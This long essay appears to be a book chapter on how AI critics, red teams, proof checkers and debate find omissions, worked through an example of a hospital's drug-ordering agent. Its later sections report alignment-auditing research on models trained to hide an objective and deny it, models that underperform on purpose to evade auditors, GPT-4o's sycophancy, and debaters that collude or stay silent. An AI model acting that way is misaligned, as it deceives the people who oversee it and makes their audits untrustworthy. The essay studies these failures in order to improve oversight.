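AI reviewers focus more on a paper's appendix than human reviewers do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences and found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models mostly raised fine technical details that were not central to the paper, while human reviewers concentrated on its presentation and core idea.

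This habit has some value for completeness. Few people read an appendix closely, and an attachment to a hospital's plan could easily contain a rationing clause or an order without a unit. The habit becomes a problem when the critic can make only a few points and half of them are about the appendix.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with comments from three AI review systems and found a similar division of labour. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new or its scope too narrow. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about experiments, claims and mathematics.

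Part of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They analysed the AI systems' comments on particular passages but excluded the accompanying general feedback, where criticism of the whole paper would naturally go. One of the systems, OpenAIReview, also reads a paper passage by passage with a fixed list of checks. A critic with different instructions might say more about the paper as a whole.

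The division still matters for the option the officer left out, the pharmacy's simple system of reorder cards. All three of the officer's options used the agent. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to question the purpose of the whole plan, much as a peer reviewer asks whether a study was worth doing. A critic that goes through the plan line by line could find many faults in each option without suggesting a fourth.

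The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues also wrote comments on what the AI reviewers did well and badly. The strengths they mentioned most often were attention to statistics and methods, reading the submitted code, technical knowledge, and checking one section against another. In one physics paper, an AI reviewer was the only reviewer to check an equation in the text against the algorithm, and it found that they did not match. The scientist who rated this point wrote that they did not regularly read code because it would take too long.

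Kim and colleagues sorted the negative comments into 16 recurring weaknesses. The five most common made up almost three-quarters of the total:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Reporting something as missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeating what the other AI reviewers said | 28 |
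| Vague or wordy criticism | 24 |

The first three can all produce false reports of omissions. In a particle-physics paper, GPT-5.2 correctly pointed out that the authors had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. But the scientist who rated the point explained that collaborations at CERN normally keep this information internal. The missing detail was not an omission by the field's norms, but GPT-5.2 lacked knowledge of them.

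The third weakness is that AI reviewers make plain mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material. When an AI reviewer has read more files than fit in its context, it summarises them and loses details. An officer can check such a claim quickly by searching the plan, so it wastes less time than most false alarms.

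Users of a public version of OpenAIReview had similar complaints. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 283 comments that users had voted down. It classed 39% as false alarms and 15% as unreasonable requests for detail, but 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed.

### The arithmetic of adding critics

If one AI critic finds only part of what is missing, the obvious next step is to use several. Suppose each critic has a probability p of raising a given risk, and that whether one critic raises it tells us nothing about whether another will. All k critics then miss the risk with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one raises it, as with Nielsen and Landauer's usability testers, is

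1 − (1 − p)^k

If each critic independently has a 40% chance of finding any given missing risk (p = 0.4), three critics would find 78% of the missing risks and ten would find 99%. On this calculation, a large enough panel would find nearly all the risks even though each critic alone would miss most of them.

The calculation fails if the critics tend to miss the same risks. Suppose that half of the missing risks are familiar ones, which each critic raises with probability 0.8, and that no critic ever raises the other half. Each critic still finds 40% on average, but the panel does much worse:

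| Number of critics | Every risk has a 40% chance | Half have an 80% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

For two critics that raise shares p and q of the risks, the exact relation is

share that at least one raises = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − covariance

This covariance also distorts capture–recapture. It lowers the panel's recall by exactly as much as it raises the share of risks that both critics find, so a panel of similar critics finds fewer risks but appears more complete.

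There are two main reasons to expect a positive covariance. Some risks are hard for anyone to think of, so even people who have never met will tend to miss the same ones. Models also learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, which can give them blind spots that people don't share. A human reviewer may help with those blind spots, but adding more models or more people with the same background won't do much about the risks that are hard for anyone to think of.

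### How real panels compare with independent ones

Three studies give enough figures to check the formula. Kim and colleagues found that a single model raised, on average, 26.9% of the points human reviewers raised. Three independent critics at that rate would together raise 1 − 0.731³, or 61%. The three models in the study together raised 46%, about as many as two independent critics would raise.

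The second check uses errors that Nguyen and colleagues had an AI model insert into papers from eight fields. They ran OpenAIReview with six models on 24 of the papers. It caught 71.6% of the errors with GPT-5.5, the best of the six, and between 33.0% and 68.1% with the others. Together, the six models caught 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, all six would have caught 99%, and the best two alone would have caught 91%.

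Not all of that shortfall shows a common blind spot. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand, two turned out not to be errors and five were ambiguous. Good reviewers would all ignore a harmless change, and the scoring would count this as a shared miss. Those seven cases are 17.5% of the sample, close to the 16.7% of inserted errors that all six models missed. The models may have missed quite different errors, but we can't tell from the benchmark how many of the shared misses were real.

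These results also mostly concern errors of commission. The inserted errors included changed signs in equations, false claims and misinterpreted results, though a few were omissions, such as a missing case in a proof. To get credit, a critic had to quote the altered passage and explain what was wrong with it, but an unforeseen risk has no passage to quote. Since models are generally worse at detecting omissions than errors of commission, the officer should not expect one critic to find 72% of the risks a plan leaves out, or six critics to find 83%.

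The third check uses reviewers that all run on the same model. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) studied 20 of its author's submissions to computer-architecture conferences. A program chose AI reviewers for each paper from a pool of 200, each with instructions describing a speciality and a way of reviewing. A panel of four reviewers running on Claude Opus 4.7 raised 72% of the human reviewers' points. A panel of ten raised 85%, compared with the 96% expected if the reviewers had been independent.

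| Panel | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, human reviewers' points (Kim and colleagues) | 61% | 46% |
| Six models, inserted errors (Nguyen and colleagues) | 99% | 83% |
| Ten reviewers on one model, human reviewers' points (Wu) | 96% | 85% |

The studies scored matches differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the panels. Wu counted a human point as found if an AI comment took a related angle on it, and ten reviewers wrote 94 comments per paper. Kim and colleagues counted a point only if the AI made the same criticism, and they allowed each model five points. In all three cases, though, the panel found clearly more than one critic would and clearly less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every point is equally easy to find, so a human panel would probably fall short of its predictions too.

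### Do models overlap more than people?

To find out whether models have common blind spots, we need to compare pairs of models with pairs of people. Kim and colleagues did this by comparing every point in one review with every point in another. About 21% of the pairs of points matched when both reviews came from AI models, compared with about 3% when both came from people.

The limit on the AI reviews accounts for part of the sevenfold difference. If two reviewers make five points each and share one, one of the 25 possible pairs of points matches, or 4%. If they make ten points each and share two, two of the 100 possible pairs match, or 2%. The reviewers share a fifth of their points in both cases, but the match rate is twice as high for the shorter reviews.

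We can roughly correct for this by multiplying each rate by the average length of a review. On this estimate, each point in one AI review had about 0.9 matching points in the other AI review, compared with about 0.3 for a pair of human reviews, so the AI reviews overlapped about three times as much. The limit may also have raised the overlap by leading every model to choose the most obvious problems.

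The human figure is also uncertain, because an AI judge decided which review points matched. In a test set, it recognised 87% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that were different. When only about 3% of pairs truly match, false matches are about as common as real ones. After correcting for these errors, Kim and colleagues estimated that 5.1% of all pairings between a point in a human review and a point in an AI review matched, with a wide confidence interval of 0.3% to 9.0%.

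Even with these doubts, the scientists' comments support the conclusion that the models resemble each other, since 28 scientists complained that the AI reviewers repeated one another. Using models from different companies therefore helps less than one might hope. The choice of models can also matter. Nguyen and colleagues compared where the models had commented and found that, on average per paper, GPT-5.5 criticised about six paragraphs that no other model had, while Claude Opus 4.7, the second-best model on its own, added fewer than one.

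### What to add after the first AI critic

An officer who already has one AI critic can run it again, use another model, give the critic a different task or ask a person. Wu's results suggest that changing the task is more promising than adding reviewers who look for the same things. Ten AI reviewers missed 111 of 687 human comments across the 20 papers. According to the tool's own diagnosis, no AI reviewer had been given the relevant angle in 92 of those cases, and in the other 19 a suitable reviewer had read the paper but not raised the point.

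If the diagnosis is right, most of the misses came from how the tool chose its reviewers. An officer could have one critic consider supply problems, another what other hospitals would do, and a third options without AI. Like checking a list item by item, this depends on someone thinking of the angles. Wu also did not test the diagnosis by adding the missing reviewers and checking whether they found the missed points.

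The panel found 96% of the major points that human reviewers raised, 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. Only 6 of the 111 comments it missed concerned major problems. That is encouraging for an officer who cares mainly about severe risks. But these figures cover only problems that human reviewers had noticed, and generous matching may have inflated them.

Larger panels also produce more comments to read. Going from four AI reviewers to ten raised the number of comments per paper from 38 to 94, and the number that matched no human point from 9 to 29. The larger panel found four or five more of the roughly 34 human points on an average paper. Grouping similar comments reduces the reading. Wu sorted the 94 comments into about 29 groups, and the ten groups that the tool ranked highest contained more than half of the human points the panel had found.

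Another human reviewer will often raise more new points than an AI reviewer would. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about three-quarters of one person's points were missing from another person's review of the same paper, and human reviews were twice as long as the AI ones. People also know what is normal in their field and are more likely to question a whole project. Some, such as a purchasing clerk, may remember things that no document records. But human review is slow. Wu estimates that reviewing a single computer-architecture paper takes about a day.

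So it makes sense to use AI critics first for laborious checks, such as comparing the plan with its appendices, and to have human reviewers work on different questions. For example, the officer could ask the pharmacist who opposed the agent what the hospital could do instead, and get an answer before sharing the AI reviews.

The overlap between models also affects how the officer should interpret a panel that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan omits one serious risk, and that each of three critics would raise it with probability 0.4 if it were missing. Suppose also that they never raise a false alarm. If all three say nothing and they are independent, the chance that the risk is missing falls to

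0.5 × 0.6³ / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5) = 18%

If the three critics always find and miss the same things, silence from all three is no more informative than silence from one, and the chance of an omission falls only to 38%. Real panels are somewhere between this case and full independence, so an officer who treats three models as three independent opinions will be too confident that the plan is complete.

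## Red teaming and the search for counterexamples

When several critics report nothing, the officer has to guess how strongly that suggests nothing was left out. Some omissions don't require a guess, because a critic can prove them with a counterexample, such as an order that the agent gets wrong.

### One bad order is enough

The officer's claim that "the agent never orders a dangerous quantity" covers every situation the agent could face. A single dangerous order would refute it, however many safe orders the officer has seen. A counterexample is a situation that could really arise at the hospital and in which the agent places a dangerous order. The officer can check both conditions quickly by running the agent in a simulation and showing the order to a pharmacist.

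Finding the order can take far longer. Suppose the agent's order depends on which drug is running low (2,000 possibilities), its stock level (100), the kind of supplier notice (50) and the order form (20). That makes 200 million situations. If the agent goes wrong only for insulin pens on the one form that has no field for the unit, the fault affects 100 × 50 = 5,000 of them, or one in 40,000. A thousand random tests would have about a 2.5% chance of finding it. A tester who wonders what happens when the unit is missing could find it on the first try.

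So the critic still has to think of something nobody mentioned, which models do poorly. But wrong guesses take less effort to rule out here. The officer might spend an hour looking into an invented supply risk, while a harmless order can be ruled out with one run of the simulation. The critic can therefore guess freely, as long as someone has defined "dangerous" well enough to test.

### How often models find a counterexample

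Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested this skill on computer programs. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect solutions to programming competition problems. For each one, a model has to construct an input that obeys the problem's rules but makes the program fail. The best models did this for fewer than 9% of the programs, although their ratings suggested they could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch.

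A model that can write a correct program could run it alongside the faulty one and look for differences in their outputs. But this exposes the fault only if the model tries one of the rare inputs that trigger it.

Newer models do much better on a similar task. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, collected faulty programs that had passed a weak set of tests and asked models to break them. GPT-5 Mini succeeded 51.4% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.7%. Three other models took the test both with and without reasoning first:

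| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

The rise from 9% to 65% isn't a clean measure of progress, because the two studies used different programs and the models in the later one had a system that let them run code and revise failed attempts. The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret, since the programs and the system stayed the same.

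Shi and colleagues also measured something close to marginal recall. On 1,000 ordinary problems, an existing collection of tests rejected 85.7% of the wrong programs. Adding the new inputs raised this to 96.3%, so they caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that the existing tests had missed. The gain might be smaller on new programs, because the system designed its inputs to break specific programs.

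The strongest systems have gone well beyond these benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The singularity is a counterexample to the idea that a smooth flow always stays smooth, which mathematicians had been trying to prove or disprove for decades.

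### Counterexamples to things that are true

If a program can check each proposed counterexample, a model can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) applied this to mathematics in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They made true theorems false by removing one condition from each, and wrote a small program for each theorem that tests a proposed counterexample in about an eighth of a second. Six commercial models refuted between 42% and 58% of the false theorems on the first attempt. With eight attempts, the best success rate was 77%.

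These programs are a far better filter than the model that judged its own synonyms in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A person reviewed 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted and found that 99 were valid.

The same study shows that a critic that learns only to object can end up rejecting true claims. Zouak and colleagues trained a small model on nothing but counterexamples. It learned what a counterexample looks like but not when one exists, and it called 70% of true theorems false. In one case it tried to refute a theorem about limits of continuous functions with a textbook sequence that doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

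Further training largely fixed this. The researchers rewarded the model only when its counterexample disproved the theorem's conclusion, and the share of true theorems it recognised rose to about 75%, compared with 36% before any training. A version that also gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions was less successful when the question was worded as in training. With partial credit, a bad counterexample earned more reward than admitting that there was none.

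A critic of the hospital's plan could pick up the same habit if its developers reward it for finding faults and never for approving a sound plan. Running a simulation would rule out its false counterexamples about orders, but there is no comparable test for the supply risks it invents.

These scores probably overstate how many unknown faults the models would find, because both studies used only faults that had already been detected. Zouak and colleagues tested models only on false theorems for which another model had already found a counterexample. The programs that Shi and colleagues used had all failed a competition's official tests.

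### How a proof checker exposes a missing case

Testing can refute the officer's claim, but can prove it only if the tests cover every situation. A proof can cover them all at once. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step.

Suppose the agent's developers try to prove in Lean that no order exceeds a safe amount, and they split the proof into cases for orders in millilitres, pens and boxes. If they prove the first two and forget boxes, Lean rejects the proof and shows the unproved case, so no reviewer has to think of it. A human could easily read the same argument on paper without noticing the missing case.

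The largest test of this so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives the full list of these groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The list consists of the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families "of Lie type" and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), much of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete.

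The history of the sporadic groups shows that a long search without new results can still miss many cases. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five in the 1860s and 1870s. Nearly a century passed before Zvonimir Janko found another in 1965, the first of 21 more.

About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, recounts that the proof still had a gap when mathematicians announced it as finished in 1983. Closing the gap in 2004 took another 1,221 pages.

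In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, published a complete version in Lean. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state, but 34 were more serious departures from the published record.

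The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use in proving that the list is complete (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion, which stood for 40 years in one of the most important proofs in the subject. 虎嗅网 gives the counterexample, a group called PSL₂(49). The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it another way.

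Lean exposes a forgotten condition (an omission) in the same way as a false assertion (a commission), because in both cases the next step doesn't follow. Of the methods covered so far, only this one has complete recall by design, since Lean accepts a proof only when no step is missing.

But Lean also rejects proofs over gaps that no mathematician would mind. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, while Lean requires every one. People still have to judge whether a particular gap matters. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, describes how Axiom's system flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann stated in 1976 but never proved. When Scott Kominers, who teaches the theorem at Harvard, called his colleagues about it, they seemed untroubled and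 said that Aumann knew this.

### When the theorem leaves something out

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people cared about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The lines look right and Lean accepts them as a valid statement, but they omit the condition that a, b and c must be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

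In that example someone would notice the mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove. The mathematician Baez reports that an AI prover called Aristotle "solved" one open problem with a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formal statement. A formal statement can also be correct but cover too little. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

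The hospital could make both mistakes. A theorem that no order exceeds 15 would hold for an order of 15 boxes. If the developers' definition of "unit" lists only millilitres and pens, the proof doesn't need to cover boxes, and Lean will accept it. A theorem about maximum quantities also leaves out orders that are too small. In each case the omission is in the statement being proved, not in the proof, so the checker can't detect it.

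People can at least review a statement more easily than a proof. When AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, humans wrote only the one line that states it, according to Anthropic. That line uses notions that a trusted library already defines. The classification of finite simple groups needed about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a theorem that gives a complete list, because a wrong definition of one group would usually leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. The hospital example has no such protection against a wrong definition of "dangerous quantity", which no library defines.

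Models can also help test statements. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a model that looks for counterexamples to formal versions of theorems already known to be correct. If it finds one, the formal translation must be wrong. The officer could similarly ask a critic to describe an order that satisfies the formal rule but that a pharmacist would refuse to sign.

### Red teaming and the two things it can measure

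Nobody can prove that an AI system will behave well, so developers search for failures, a practice called red teaming. Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for red teaming language models. Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions that elicited harmful replies from another. Ganguli and colleagues recruited people to provoke harmful replies and published nearly 39,000 of these attempts.

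It is natural to summarise such work by its success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. Completeness depends on something else, which is how many of the different kinds of failure the team found. Suppose the ordering agent can fail in ten ways and two red teams each make 1,000 attempts:

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produce a failure | 300 | 12 |
| Success rate | 30% | 1.2% |
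| Kinds of failure found | 1 | 8 |
| Coverage of kinds | 10% | 80% |

The first team found 300 failures, all caused by orders without a unit. Its success rate is useful because it shows that this fault is easy to trigger, but one repair to the order form would prevent all 300 failures and leave nine other faults in place. Rewarding an automated red team for each success encourages this kind of repetition.

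Real red teams can't fill in the last row because they don't know how many kinds of failure exist. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known set of failures.

### How many planted behaviours auditors find

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams of people to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams identified the objective. They also mention a later exercise in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

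One hidden objective isn't enough to estimate recall, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and denies it when asked. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

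The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, a second model that generates a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was lenient, since the investigator could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably find more.

The averages conceal large differences between behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries from Petri, another automated auditor, and its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But the two versions were good at different things:

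| Planted behaviour | Conversation alone | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Anyone who chose the method with the higher average would lose most of the second row. The summaries also narrowed the search. Investigators that read them questioned the model about a third as often, and half of those runs asked about ideas taken from the summaries. Programmers in Tufano and colleagues' study similarly narrowed their search when they started from ChatGPT's review.

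Investigators often failed to identify a planted behaviour even when they had the evidence. One such behaviour makes a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard, which matches Chen and colleagues' finding on judging and listing.

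Recall also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type future models will most resemble, so it would be unwise to expect any one of these percentages to hold in a real audit.

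### What people and automated auditors each miss

There is little direct evidence on how often human and automated red teams find the same failures. The closest comparison concerns faults in benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a task that asked for all the genes that met a certain condition. The official solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, which all five AI models noticed and the experts had missed. In another case, the experts added a formatting rule that the task arguably didn't need, while the automated auditor was more restrained. Two cases are too few to show how much the human and automated findings overlap.

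Some failures become clear only after the public starts using a system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that none of its evaluations before release had specifically tracked this. The only sign of the problem was that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had no specific counterexample to show, the measured results looked good, and OpenAI released the update. Running the existing tests more times would not have exposed the problem, because the evaluations lacked a test for sycophancy.

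### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the hospital tries the agent on 1,000 randomly chosen real situations and sees no dangerous orders. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the officer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But if the agent places 50,000 orders a year, that could still mean up to 150 dangerous ones. The test also provides no evidence about situations outside the pool the hospital sampled from, such as next winter's shortage.

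A red team doesn't sample at random, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. What matters is its recall. Assume, as with the three silent critics, a 50% chance of a serious fault and no false alarms. If the red team's recall for such faults is r, the chance that the fault exists after a clean report is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

The middle three rows below use recall figures from Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments.

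| Recall of the search | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 22% | 44% |
| 36% | 39% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 90% | 9% |

An audit at the level of the hardest models barely changes the officer's estimate. The first row applies to any kind of fault the red team never thinks to look for, however many hours it spends looking for other kinds.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses the same problem for audits that do find failures. If the share of failures an audit detects is known, dividing the number found by that share gives an estimate of the total. For example, finding six failures with an audit that detects 30% of them suggests about 20 in total. If the share is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is. The paper adds that the share may fall as systems become more capable, since the misaligned behaviour that remains may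 be the kind that evades audits. Measured alignment could then stay level while true alignment falls towards zero.

A clean report may also mean that the auditor never carried out the test. *ANCHOR* (2026) is a method for checking whether AI agents will help a malicious user cause serious harm, and the auditor has to play that user. Existing automated auditors either refused the role or failed to elicit the harmful behaviour, which made the agents look safer than they were. Before counting a clean report in the agent's favour, the officer should read the record of what the critic tried.

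## Whether a critic will mention what it could mention

A critic may report nothing because it found nothing or because it withheld something. Premise 3 is that a critic will raise the considerations it can produce when the overseer asks for a critique. Models sometimes fail to do this because they can't describe a flaw they have detected, but they may also stay quiet because their training rewarded silence. Debate is the best-known proposal for penalizing that silence.

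### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. For the hospital's plan, the argument that a damaging omission will come out goes like this:

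1. One AI defends the plan and another attacks it.
2. The attacker wins only if the judge turns against the plan, so it gains by raising any serious risk that the defender left out.
3. The defender can expect this, so it does better to disclose the risk and deal with it at the start.
4. Either way, the safety officer hears about the risk before deciding.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice suggests Alaska for a holiday and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each mentions something the other had left out. The pharmacy's reorder cards could come up in the same way, as an option better than all three of the officer's.

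The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. For omissions, it must also assume that the attacker will think of the missing risk and prefer it to every other objection.

### One winning point is enough

Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree of points and replies. A debate follows one path through that tree and was never meant to list every consideration. If the attacker can win by showing that the agent might order 15 boxes of insulin pens, the attacker has no reason to mention hoarding. The officer then rightly rejects the plan but still doesn't know about the other 17 missing risks.

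The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows that a judge may need to see very little of the evidence. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image, taking turns to reveal six pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The honest program won 88.9% of the debates, whereas the judge identified only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The images have 784 pixels, so the judge usually reached the right verdict after seeing less than 1% of the image.

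The rules let the programs reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, so the honest side couldn't show that a spot was blank. Most of the lies that fooled the judge were false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rule probably caused this, since a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke would have exposed the lie. A debate in which the attacker can only dispute what the plan says would have similar trouble with omissions.

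The officer could find more risks by changing the debate question from "Should we approve this plan?" to "Does this list contain every serious risk?" An attacker needs a decisive objection to win the first debate, but can win the second by naming any serious risk missing from the list. The officer could then add that risk and debate the longer list. At one risk per debate, finding all 18 would take 18 debates. When the attacker finally loses, the officer learns only that it had no convincing risks left to raise.

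### Shared ignorance and shared silence

An attacker can't raise a risk that neither AI knows about. Irving and colleagues suggest running both sides on the same model, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But two copies of a model also know the same things. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) shows mathematically that debate loses its advantage over a single-model method when the debaters have identical training data. Models from different companies also share some blind spots.

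Both sides might also know about a risk and say nothing. Rivalry should prevent this, because the attacker would give up a chance to win by staying silent. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both sides for appearing honest, since they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. But a scoring rule can't guarantee that the models try to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes both sides "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". That assumption is doubtful if both debaters are copies of the ordering agent and would prefer to see it approved.

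A debater can even win honestly while serving another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) imagines a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One side proves that it is, but picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. Similarly, an attacker could defeat the hospital's plan by citing only real faults that a rival vendor's product avoids. The verdict would be right, but the officer would get a slanted list of risks.

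### Making the judge care

Debaters have a reason to choose points the judge will understand. Explaining hoarding takes some knowledge of supply chains, so an attacker may prefer a vivid but less important fault. Recchia and colleagues raise the related concern that a model may reach a judgement by recognising patterns it can't explain, and that debate could then reward it for defending whatever is easiest to argue.

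*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a critic trained with the correct answers to maths problems learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When the same answers were used instead to train it to convince a weaker AI judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, the judge checked the critic's claims, and debate improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and debate made no difference. Human judges may also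 discount what an attacker says, as they would with a devil's advocate.

### Flaws hidden in long arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Their simplest example concerns a huge number that is not prime. The liar claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which one, the debater would need information about the factors, which are extremely hard to find.

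Liars can use the same trick on ordinary questions by making many plausible claims, any of which could be false, without knowing where the error is. If one of the 200 steps in a vendor's safety argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The attacker can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest attacker could say the same about a sound argument.

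Barnes and Christiano also found that a debater could give a false impression using only correct claims, much as the vendor's report on its six-month trial did. Their rules required the opponent to pick one claim to dispute, but none of the claims was false. They solved this by also asking which answer was better given everything in that round, which let the opponent object to the overall impression.

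*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from an error that nobody can locate, because the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities.

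Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99.9% certain, the conclusion is 90% certain, but at 99% per step it falls to 37%. The method rejects unstable arguments like this even when they are correct. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the current version fixes by redefining stability.

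The paper's "completeness" guarantee means that honest provers can win with a true claim, not that every consideration will be mentioned. If the claim were that the officer's list contains every serious risk, the estimator could give it a probability of 20% without naming any missing risk. The officer would know not to trust the list but would still have to find the hoarding risk.

### Verdicts improve, but nobody counts the omissions

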